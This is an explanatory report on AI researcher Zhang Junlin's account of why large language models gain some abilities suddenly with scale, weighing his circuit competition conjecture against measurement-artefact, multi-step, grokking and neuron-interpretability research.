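# Zhang Junlin on why large language models gain abilities suddenly

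## Who Zhang Junlin is and what he set out to explain

Zhang Junlin (张俊林) is an artificial-intelligence researcher at Sina Weibo, the Chinese company behind the social network Weibo. He writes long essays for Chinese readers explaining large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. As developers made these models bigger, most of their skills improved gradually, but a few seemed to appear suddenly. For example, small models got almost no three-digit sums right, and then a larger one could do them. Researchers call such skills emergent abilities. In a 2023 essay, Zhang proposed that a large model builds internal pathways for these tasks that a small model fails to build. This was part of his answer to the broader question of how a program that learns only to predict the next word could end up intelligent.

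Zhang published the essay, 世界的参数倒影 ("The world's reflection in parameters"), on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. He wrote it in May 2023 or later, since he cites a paper OpenAI released that month as the company's newest work. The essay grew out of a section he had cut from a survey of language-model techniques in January. In that section he suggested that training leaves a hidden web of linked concepts in the model, and that a prompt activates some of them, which then activate their neighbours. He cut it because the survey was too long and he had little evidence. By the time he wrote the essay, he thought the idea was too crude, though not wrong.

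Zhang compares his method to assembling a jigsaw puzzle. No one arguing his position had studied the question directly, so he collected findings from papers with other aims and filled the gaps with inference. He calls the result an unverified conjecture and asks readers to treat it with care. This report takes his views on emergence from that essay alone. It does not draw on the text of a talk he gave on the subject in 2023, where he may have developed the idea further.

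He was still at Sina Weibo in June 2026, when *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) listed him as last author, without a job title. The model has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, which is very small by current standards. It scored 94.3 on the 2026 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, level with a DeepSeek model of 671 billion parameters. An earlier report from the same group, *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), disputed the consensus that small models cannot reason well. Zhang helped to build these models after he had explained why small models fail.

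### Predicting the next token

A language model learns from text by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. Given the start of a sentence, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable in similar contexts. The error on one token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The error is 1 bit if p was one half, 3 bits if p was one eighth, and zero if p was 1. The average of these errors over a text is the pre-training loss, and lower is better.

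People in the field have long disagreed about whether this procedure can produce intelligence. Zhang opens with a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, talk by telegraph over an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of the signals without knowing what any of them refers to, then cuts the line and answers both people itself. On one view, a language model works like the octopus, stitching together phrases that tend to occur together. Zhang names the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the linguist Noam Chomsky as the best-known people who deny that next-token prediction can yield intelligence. OpenAI, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Zhang himself think it can.

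Zhang opens with an argument borrowed from a Stanford talk by Jack Rae, then at OpenAI. Suppose a sender on Earth and a receiver on Mars hold identical copies of an untrained model, and the sender wants to transmit a large text in as few bits as possible. For each token, the sender's model produces probabilities, and arithmetic coding turns the actual token into a code of about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The receiver's copy produces the same probabilities, so the receiver can decode the token. Both copies then make the same training update before the next token. The total sent is the model's program code plus the codes for all the tokens, whose lengths are the model's per-token errors. With a vocabulary of N tokens, a model that has learned nothing needs log₂ N bits per token and saves nothing, while a perfect predictor needs zero. Training a language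 model therefore amounts to compressing its training text, and a lower loss means a shorter code.

Zhang links compression to intelligence through the principle of minimum description length, which holds that the best explanation of some data is the shortest accurate one, because a short description has to exploit the regularities behind the data. His example is a list of the first ten thousand primes, which one sentence can replace if the receiver has the concept of a prime number. He tested this by describing the task in wording that a model was unlikely to have met in training. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, managed the task, while a smaller model produced gibberish. One prompt tried on two models is only anecdotal evidence, but Zhang returns to the missing concept later in his account of emergence.

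He also roughly estimates that Meta's LLaMA models compress text about 14-fold, compared with 8.7-fold for the best entry in the Hutter Prize, a compression contest. He reasons that if ordinary compressors exploit surface features such as word frequency, LLaMA's extra compression probably reflects deeper understanding. This inference is shaky because the contest uses one fixed extract from Wikipedia, not LLaMA's training text, and a model could also compress better because it has memorised more phrases.

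The bigger problem is that compression doesn't show which camp is right. Bender and Koller's octopus predicts the signals so well that nobody on the islands need notice the switch. Both camps expect a low loss, so settling the matter requires looking at how the network reaches its prediction. Zhang recognizes this. He writes that OpenAI had identified a means and an end without saying what kind of intelligence the model acquires, so he turns to research on the insides of networks.

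The argument has continued since, and next-token prediction no longer fully describes how developers train chatbots, which also learn from human ratings and from rewards for correct answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* goes further and says that emphasizing next-token prediction confuses levels, because a human brain predicts its next sense data in the same sense that an AI predicts tokens. Near the end of his essay, Zhang similarly compares evolution to a training run in which the parameters are genes and the task is to predict who survives. Such comparisons show that a simple goal can produce complicated machinery, but not that it did so in GPT.

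*I Predict Therefore I Am*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, studies an idealised setting where hidden concepts generate text. It proves that in this setting, under mild conditions, a model trained to predict the next token learns internal representations that approximate the logarithm of each concept's probability. This supports Zhang's side because it means a predictor can recover concepts behind the words, but the proof doesn't show whether a model can reason with them.

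### Abilities that appear with scale

Pre-training loss falls in an orderly way as models grow. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to this decline, often of the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains however large N and D are, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. Every term changes smoothly, so the predicted loss never jumps. A developer can use the formula to estimate the loss a planned model will reach, but it is harder to predict what the model will be able to do at that loss.

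Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the difficulty its usual name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of test score against training computation, the score stays near chance up to some threshold, then rises well above chance. Most of their evidence is graphs like this from earlier work.

One of them shows a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation. The score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOPs, or basic arithmetic steps), in a model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same rise only at about 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters. Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*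 (2022) describes GPT-3's performance on multi-digit addition as flat from 100 million to 13 billion parameters.

The other example is Word in Context, a test in which the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and neither did Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained with about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs. GPT-3's developers suspected that their model's design or training task was the problem, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and it beat chance without that redesign.

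Such cases are a minority. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) describes how 450 researchers assembled BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks for language models. Performance rose smoothly with model size on most of the tasks and jumped suddenly on the rest.

Wei and colleagues also pointed out that these thresholds are not fixed. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size were close to guessing, possibly because PaLM had better training data. Models with only 40 million parameters could do eight-digit addition, which is harder than anything in the GPT-3 example, once researchers had trained them to write out the intermediate results. In an extreme case, Xu and colleagues in Zhang's own group later used additional training to raise a 1.5-billion-parameter model's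 score on the 2024 AIME from 6.7 to 80.3 without changing its size. A statement that an ability "emerges at 13 billion parameters" therefore applies only to a particular family of models trained in a particular way.

Zhang's description of emergence differs a little from the standard one. He means tasks that small models can do almost nothing with and that only models past a critical size do *well*. Wei and colleagues require only that a model score clearly above chance, so PaLM's result on Word in Context may fit their definition better than his. He adds that most of the tasks involve in-context learning or chain of thought.

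In-context learning means doing a task from examples in the prompt. A user might type three film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth without a label. The model supplies the missing label without changing its parameters. All the arithmetic and word-meaning results above, except those for the specially trained adders, come from prompts of this kind. Nobody had trained the other models specifically for these tests, which is partly why their success was surprising.

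With chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, usually because the examples in the prompt do so. On mathematical word problems, this helped LaMDA only from about 10²³ FLOPs, in the version with 68 billion parameters. Smaller versions did no better with the steps than without them. Wei and colleagues also count it as an emergent ability when a technique starts to help only at a larger scale. Zhang sees the same problem with both kinds of prompt. Each has to trigger something the network learned in training, so when a small model fails, it may not have learned it or the prompt may not have triggered it.

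### A jump and a surprise

People who call an ability emergent tend to claim both that the score jumps and that nobody could have foreseen where. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that Zhang discusses, calls these two properties sharpness and unpredictability. Either can be true without the other. Water boils abruptly, but at a temperature that anyone can look up. Progress can also surprise people without a jump. For example, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a 2021 forecasting contest in which researchers badly underestimated how well language models would score on certain tests a year later.

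Wei and colleagues infer that because small models lack the ability, nobody can predict it by extrapolating from them. This is true of extrapolating the test score itself, since a flat line contains no hint of a later rise, but some other measurement on the same small models could still give warning. On six emergent BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models whose scores were still at chance level. They could not, however, use this to forecast the model size at which the scores would take off. They observed the jump directly in the scores they plotted, but its unpredictability depended on the forecasting methods available in 2022, which can improve.

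Zhang set out to explain why large language models gain some abilities suddenly as they get larger. He accepts that a badly chosen measure of performance explains some of these cases but doubts that it explains them all, so he looks for a cause inside the network. He does not offer a way to calculate in advance how large a model must be to gain a given ability.

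## Measurement, subtasks and delayed learning as explanations

The simplest explanation for a sudden ability is that the model was improving all along and the test didn't detect it. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and an exact-match score gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

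| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The last two columns score the same answers in two ways. Between the first row and the second, the model's mistakes fall from five to two, but its exact-match score rises by only 11 percentage points. When the mistakes then fall from two to nearly zero, the score rises by another 79 points.

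### The case for a measurement effect

Schaeffer and colleagues built their 2023 paper on this arithmetic. If the loss on each token is ℓ, measured in natural logarithms instead of bits, the model picks the right token with probability e^(−ℓ) and gets all k tokens of an answer right with probability of about e^(−kℓ). The loss falls smoothly as models grow, but the exponent multiplies it by the length of the answer, so accuracy on long answers rises steeply. The average number of wrong tokens is about k(1 − e^(−ℓ)), which shrinks gradually.

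Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump even when the answer is a single token. They usually give full credit if the model rates the correct option highest and none otherwise, so on a two-option question, raising the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a wrong answer into a right one. Small tests add to the problem because they can miss low success rates. A model with a true exact-match rate of 0.1% will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, and on a graph it will then look the same as a model that can't do the task at all.

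To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the answers by exact match, performance on four- and five-digit answers jumped as model size increased. They then re-scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or change to reach the right answer, and performance improved steadily with size. They also generated more test questions, and with enough of them, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match.

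They then looked for the same effect in BIG-bench. At most 5 of its 39 measures showed signs of a jump on any task. In Jason Wei's hand-annotated list of emergent abilities, exact match and multiple-choice scoring accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps on some multiple-choice tasks, but these disappeared under the Brier score. For a two-option question, that score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave the correct option.

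Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in computer vision, where they knew of no reported jumps. In one experiment, they trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks appeared to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly.

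The re-marked arithmetic is the best of this evidence because only the marking changed. But four models give very few points for judging whether a curve is smooth, and the researchers admit that errors on different tokens are not independent. The 92% figure is harder to interpret. It depends on how many BIG-bench tasks use those two measures, since a measure used for more tasks will show more jumps. The researchers also warn that anyone who searches enough combinations of task, measure and model family will find some jumps by chance. They put the number of combinations in BIG-bench at about a million, although their own estimates of 220 tasks, 40 measures and 10 model families multiply to 88,000.

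Zhang doubts that the choice of measure explains every case and calls for more research, but he doesn't say which tasks it fails to explain. He also describes the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues as showing that emergence does not really exist, which goes further than the published version. They write that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that they are not claiming language models cannot have such abilities. Zhang therefore disagrees with them less than his summary suggests.

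Later work supports his caution. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that jumps remain in the literature even for one-step predictions and continuous measures. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks the runs split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the chance of landing in the successful group rose continuously, but a graph with only one run per size could show either a jump or a smooth climb, depending on luck. The pattern held when they used continuous measures of loss, so it wasn't an effect of harsh scoring.

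Partial credit can also mislead. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) argues that a measure can confuse matters if it ignores the structure of the task. When adding numbers, for example, a model could earn partial credit by getting the length and first digit of the answer right without ever learning to carry. Its edit distance would improve smoothly even though it was not learning to add.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep-learning theory, recommends checking whether a jump remains when the measure, the prompt or the subset of questions changes. The subset matters because a mixture of easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold. It also recommends looking for a mechanism in large models that differs in kind from the one in small models. Zhang's explanation proposes such a difference.

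### Tasks with several steps

The table would be the same for ten steps of a calculation as for the ten tokens. If a model must get every step right, its success rate can rise sharply while its reliability on each step improves gradually. Zhang does not discuss this explanation by name, but he observes that emergent tasks tend to be complex.

Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares the model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak accepts the calculations of Schaeffer and colleagues but denies that all emergence is a mirage. Researchers can give partial credit for a sum by counting the wrong digits, but they may not know the steps of a hard reasoning problem until someone has solved it, so they cannot give partial credit for those steps. Even with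 a precise forecast of the loss, they may therefore be unable to predict which new problems a model will solve.

Whether the jump matters to a user depends on how useful a partly right answer is. According to Quanta Magazine, Wei and others have argued that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. The same is true of a bank account number. A translation with one wrong word in ten may still be useful, so its reader would notice gradual improvement.

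The success rate a user needs also depends on whether they can check the answer and try again. A programmer with a good automatic test can easily discard failures. If attempts are independent, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 11% cuts the average number of attempts needed from about 1,000 to 9, so the important change for this programmer happens where the graph looks nearly flat. Someone who can't check the result needs the later rise to 90%.

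The same arithmetic affects how long a task a model can finish. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) assumes that a model has the same chance of success at every step, and shows that once this chance passes about 80%, small gains in it rapidly increase the length of task the model can finish. At 80% per step, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 3 steps. At 90% the length is 6 or 7 steps, at 99% about 69, and at 99.9% nearly 700. The last two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the better one could finish tasks ten times as long. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, and one mistake can also lead to others, so the exact lengths are unreliable.

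In these examples, the model already performs each step with some reliability, but a model may also lack a necessary skill altogether. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) studies this in diffusion models, which generate images. Suppose a task combines n skills, and the model learns them independently and never forgets them. If the probability that it has learned any given skill by a certain time is q, the probability that it has learned all n is qⁿ. The more skills the task combines, the later and more sharply the ability appears.

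*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) derives a similar pattern for model size. If a model is reasonably good at individual skills, a tenfold increase in scale makes it about as good at pairs of skills, and another tenfold increase extends this to groups of four. The theory predicts at least these gains. Someone who tested only groups of four might see a surprising new ability that tests of single skills and pairs would have given warning of.

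A model that has learned the parts of a task may still be unable to combine them. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) analyses deep linear networks, which are simple enough to study mathematically. Such a network can learn both premises of an inference and still be unable to infer the conclusion. A single new fact that links two bodies of knowledge can then enable many inferences at once, much as someone who knows two family trees can work out dozens of new in-laws after hearing of one marriage. This jump is more interesting than the one in the table because something new has connected the parts. But in Rydel's theory the trigger is new evidence, and showing that adding parameters has the same effect would require a further argument.

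### Grokking

In some experiments, a network memorises its training examples early and learns the rule behind them only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found this with division modulo 97, where x ÷ y is the number z from 0 to 96 for which z × y leaves the same remainder as x after division by 97. For example, 1 ÷ 2 = 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. They trained a small transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of all the possible equations and tested it on the other half. Transformers are the type of network behind large language models. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 49 comes after 48.

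The network got nearly all its training equations right in fewer than 1,000 training steps. On the unseen equations it improved very little until about step 100,000, and it approached perfect accuracy only near step one million. The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. In a related task, when the training set held 25–30% of the equations, removing one percentage point lengthened the typical wait by 40–50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training and unseen equations rose roughly together.

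Grokking is puzzling because the network keeps changing after it already gets its training examples right. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds on an explanation that Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023. It involves two circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out a task. One circuit memorises the examples. It forms quickly, but needs larger parameters as the number of examples grows. The other computes the rule. It forms slowly, but the size of the parameters it needs doesn't depend on the number of examples. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Above a critical number of examples, the rule circuit incurs a smaller penalty than the memorising circuit, and the network eventually switches to it.

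Huang and colleagues added model size to this account. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and found that larger networks needed fewer examples to grok. A network with a hidden size of 64 reached near-perfect accuracy on unseen sums after training on 3,000 examples, while one half as wide needed 4,000. Larger networks could also memorise more. With enough data, performance on unseen sums therefore improves steadily with size, but with less data it can rise, fall and rise again. A medium-sized network may do worst because it has just enough capacity to memorise all its training examples, and too few examples for the rule to be more efficient than memorisation.

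Huang and colleagues then turned modular addition into an emergent ability. They mixed 3,000 sums with 3,000 to 6,000 subtractions that had random answers, so the network could only memorise the subtractions. Accuracy on unseen sums stayed near zero until the network was about 1,570 times as large as one that could learn the sums alone. They suggest that memorising used up the smaller networks' capacity, and that pre-training is similar because a language model has to store a vast number of facts while developing general skills.

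Each answer in this experiment is a single token, so the jump cannot come from multiplying the errors on several tokens. The researchers also split one layer of the network so that sums and subtractions used separate parameters, and the ability appeared at a smaller size, as their explanation predicts. Doubling the number of random subtractions barely changed the size at which the ability appeared, which fits their explanation less well. If only a lack of spare capacity held the ability back, more memorising should have raised that threshold. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only simple algorithmic tasks.

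Zhang does not discuss grokking in his essay. He does describe competing circuits, but they compete while a trained model is processing a prompt. The circuits that Huang and colleagues describe compete during training, and the outcome determines what the finished network can do.

#### Training time and model size

Grokking happens in one network as training goes on, whereas the graphs of Wei and colleagues mostly compare separate networks of different sizes. The division experiment also trained its network on the same equations thousands of times, while a language model usually trains on most of its text about once.

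Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking under these more realistic conditions, in ten snapshots from the training of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a text as memorised once the model's loss on it fell and stayed low. The model's scores on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge improved only after a delay, which was longer for harder material. Different groups of training texts and test questions had their own delays, so the improvements did not all come at once.

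This gives the analogy some support, with two reservations. Li and colleagues sorted the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, so a sharp rise within each group is partly a result of the sorting, and the delay is the more informative finding. They also use "memorised" loosely, since the loss on a text can be low before the model has trained on it.

The jump in grokking may itself hide gradual progress. *Li₂* (Tian, 2026) gives a mathematical account for two-layer networks. At first the output layer fits the training data using random features from the hidden layer. The hidden units then learn useful features independently, and later interact to learn the missing ones. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) found that the hidden layers changed more before the jump than a strict version of an earlier theory allows, since that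 version predicts they stay nearly fixed until then. Depending on the task and network, roughly 5–50% of the improvement in how the network represented unseen examples came before its accuracy on them began to rise. During that period, the final layer was adapting mainly to the training examples.

Chou and colleagues also re-examined a well-known case of grokking on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. The original researchers had multiplied the starting parameters by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. The network reached about 80% accuracy, while a much simpler method reaches nearly 98%. The delayed jump disappeared with normal settings. Some grokking therefore results from unusual training, so there is good reason not to assume that every sudden ability in a language model works the same way.

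Findings about training time are easier to connect to findings about model size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout training. It used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. At the two largest sizes, all ten runs learned it, while some smaller models never did. The larger models also learned it earlier on average. If a large model needs 100,000 steps to learn a task, a small one needs 200,000, and the developer stops both at 143,000, as in Pythia's training, the ability will seem to depend on size alone.

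Baherwani and colleagues also tracked the probability the model gave to the correct next token. This is a continuous measure of a single prediction, so neither exact-match scoring nor a chain of steps could have created the jump. The probability stayed very low, then rose sharply between one snapshot and the next, typically 1,000 training steps apart. The rise coincided with new patterns in the network's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When the researchers copied these patterns from the later snapshot into the earlier one, the earlier model gained most of the missing performance. The experiments used small models and short prompts, but in them the sudden change happened in the network itself, and the researchers could locate it.

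## Zhang's own explanation: circuits that small models fail to build

Zhang thinks large models suddenly manage a task because they have a complete circuit for it, and small models fail because they never built one. This is one application of his broader hypothesis about how language models work, the circuit competition conjecture (回路竞争猜想). He did not trace any circuits himself.

### From features to competing circuits

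A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a block of neurons follows the attention heads and transforms the information at each token separately. A neuron is a simple unit that outputs a number, called its activation, based on its input. A feature is something the network has learned to detect. It can be as concrete as a two-word phrase or as abstract as a text being in French.

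As Zhang reads the research, the lower layers contain many concrete features useful for many kinds of tasks, and the higher layers contain fewer, more abstract ones. Features in lower layers activate features higher up. A task circuit is a path through these features from the prompt to the next token. If the training text contains many sums like 13 + 24 = 37, a circuit for arithmetic reduces the loss, so training is likely to produce one.

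At this point, Zhang says he is starting to add his own inferences. He suggests that a model first learns features that are frequent, concrete and useful for many tasks. Training corrects the parameters when the model predicts wrongly, so a pattern that comes up often gets more corrections. Rare, specialised and abstract features come later and need more training data.

He then assumes that training encourages circuits to share parts, because this lets the same number of parameters serve more tasks. His example of a shared part is the induction head, an attention head that helps continue repeated text. If "so bad" appeared earlier and the text has reached "so" again, the induction head makes "bad" more likely as the next word. Researchers had found induction heads inside a larger GPT-2 circuit that works out who receives something in a sentence about two people. The example shows that circuits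 can share parts, but not how common this is.

This sharing makes circuits for different tasks overlap, mostly in the lower layers, so a prompt activates parts of several circuits at once. Given "17 × 3 =", a model might partly activate both a multiplication circuit and an addition circuit. In Zhang's account, the right circuit usually grows stronger from layer to layer while the others fade, and the model answers 51. If the addition circuit becomes strongest instead, the model answers 20. He expects complex tasks to fail more often because their circuits overlap with more other circuits.

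Zhang uses the same idea to explain why models confidently state falsehoods, and why extra training on one subject can damage other skills. This flexibility makes the conjecture hard to test, because whatever answer a model gives, one can say afterwards that the circuit behind it was the strongest. A real test would measure the strength of the circuits first and then use it to predict the answer.

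### Why a small model would fail

Under the conjecture, a small model may fail at a task because it has no circuit for it, or because it has one that nearly always loses to other circuits. Zhang thinks the first is the more likely cause of emergence. He suggests that small models are worse at forming abstract concepts, so a circuit may lack a concept it depends on. They may also have difficulty connecting the many parts of a complex task into a long pathway. Once a larger model completes the pathway, it can suddenly do the task.

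His example of a missing concept is the prime number. He concludes from his test with the reworded request for primes that GPT-3.5 had learned the concept and the smaller model had not.

The test can't support so strong a conclusion, because the smaller model may have known what primes are but failed to understand the unusual request. It may also have had a circuit for primes that lost the competition, which is the explanation Zhang considers less likely. GPT-3.5's success is ambiguous too, since an unusual request can still prompt a model to recite a memorised list. Asking both models in plain words whether various large numbers are prime would have been more informative. Even then, a difference in their answers could come from their training rather than their size.

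The specially trained adders that Wei and colleagues described, and the mathematics models from Zhang's own group, suggest that small networks can hold complicated circuits. His explanation is therefore more plausible as a claim about what ordinary pre-training builds in a small model than about what could fit in one. Their success doesn't show which of his two explanations is right, because the extra training could have built missing circuits or strengthened weak ones.

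#### Why examples in the prompt help

A prompt can't activate a circuit that the model doesn't have. Zhang therefore has to explain why many emergent abilities appear only when the prompt contains examples. He suggests that a large model's circuit for a complex task is complete but weak compared with competing circuits. Examples activate the circuit before the real question arrives, which helps it override the others. Examples with written-out reasoning similarly help a more detailed reasoning circuit when the model might otherwise use a simpler one. He guesses that code and scientific papers in the training text help build such reasoning circuits, because the parts of these texts depend closely on one another.

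This would explain why examples help large models and not small ones. But the same pattern could arise if small models had a very weak circuit that the examples didn't strengthen enough.

Zhang imagines a second way for examples to help. A more powerful version of the induction head could compare a new film review with the reviews in the prompt and copy the label of the most similar one. This would work even if the model had no circuit for judging reviews. He uses this copying to explain why models do worse when researchers swap the labels in the examples, so that praise counts as "negative". When the new review is favourable, the circuit for judging reviews still favours "positive", but copying favours "negative". So an improvement from examples doesn't by itself show that the model already had a circuit for the task.

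### The studies behind the conjecture

The best evidence Zhang cites for task circuits is *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). They gave the smallest GPT-2 model prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is a number above 32. Over 10,000 prompts, the model gave possible end years an average of 81.7 percentage points more probability than impossible ones.

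To find the components responsible, the researchers changed the start year to one ending in 01 and fed this altered version into selected parts of the network. A part mattered if this made the model give more probability to impossible years. They found seven attention heads that carry the start year to the end of the prompt, and four neuron blocks that use it to favour later years.

The researchers then gave the real start year only to this circuit and the altered year to the rest of the network. The model still favoured possible years by 72.7 points. When they swapped the two years, it favoured impossible years by 36.6 points. Other tasks that involve comparing numbers activated the same circuit, which fits Zhang's assumption about reuse.

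This is strong evidence that next-token prediction can build a circuit for a task. But Hanna and colleagues studied only one small model, which could already do the task. They didn't compare it with a model that couldn't, so their work doesn't show that failure comes from a missing circuit.

Zhang cites *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) on the differences between small and large models. In it, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, many neurons responded to unrelated phrases. No single neuron reliably identified "social security", for example, but the sum of three neurons did. This is called superposition, and it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. Other neurons, mostly in the middle layers, seemed to respond to only one feature, such as French text.

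Switching off one French neuron raised loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. Zhang explains the difference by feature splitting. On this view, a small model has one general neuron for a feature, while a large model also has specialised neurons for different contexts, so losing one neuron has less effect.

He presents this as the paper's explanation of the French result, but Gurnee and colleagues suggested splitting to explain why larger models don't always need fewer neurons to represent a feature. They gave the example that a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting, where a small one has a single neuron for text in capitals. A simpler possible explanation of the French result is that the largest model, which had more than 40 times as many neurons as the smallest, had several that detected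 French in much the same way.

Zhang also relies on a finding that larger models represent more features with single neurons. He infers that they have learned more abstract concepts. But the trend held only on average. Some features needed about the same number of neurons in every model, and the smallest models represented a few of the simplest features with the fewest neurons. The models studied were also smaller than the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model whose arithmetic score rose sharply. The researchers acknowledged that, because of emergent abilities, they might have missed something important about the largest models.

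### Later evidence on neurons

More recent work challenges the idea that networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the AI company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. The figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

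Part of this work supports Zhang. Cammarata trained versions of an image-recognition network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one that responded to many kinds of car, and larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. Zhang similarly describes small models as having a blurred picture of the world and large models a sharp one. This is more direct evidence of splitting than the French result, although it comes from an image network.

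However, neurons were understandable at every size, so an understandable neuron is not a sign of a large model. This weakens Zhang's inference from single-concept neurons to abstract concepts. A small model could have a single-concept neuron for each of its features but have fewer or broader features than a large model.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of another model, found that most neurons have one function or one that matters far more than the rest. Some have several unrelated functions. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that many of the weak responses to unrelated text matter little.

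*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to prompts about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

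They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so Zhang was probably wrong to believe that single neurons store facts about the world. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, which fits his broader idea that features activate one another.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twenty-fold. Larger models may therefore use bigger circuits, as Zhang expects, though a count of neurons doesn't show how they are connected.

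Zhang's theory of competition is compatible with most of these corrections. He says circuits overlap because they share useful parts, which could happen even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. But these studies don't test his explanation of emergence, because none of them compared a model that had gained an emergent ability with one that hadn't.

### Does a missing circuit explain a jump?

A missing circuit would explain why a small model fails and a large one succeeds. It would explain a sudden jump only if the circuit appears over a narrow range of sizes, or if an almost complete circuit is nearly useless. Zhang relies on the second when he says the ability appears once the pathway is complete.

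Hanna and colleagues found something like this when they tested other sets of components as possible circuits for comparing years. Sets that broke every path from the start year to the answer performed very poorly. Among sets that preserved at least one path, performance improved with each additional component shared with the full circuit. Completing a first path may therefore bring a sudden gain, followed by more gradual ones. But the researchers tested parts of a finished network, and a larger model may not gain its parts one at a time.

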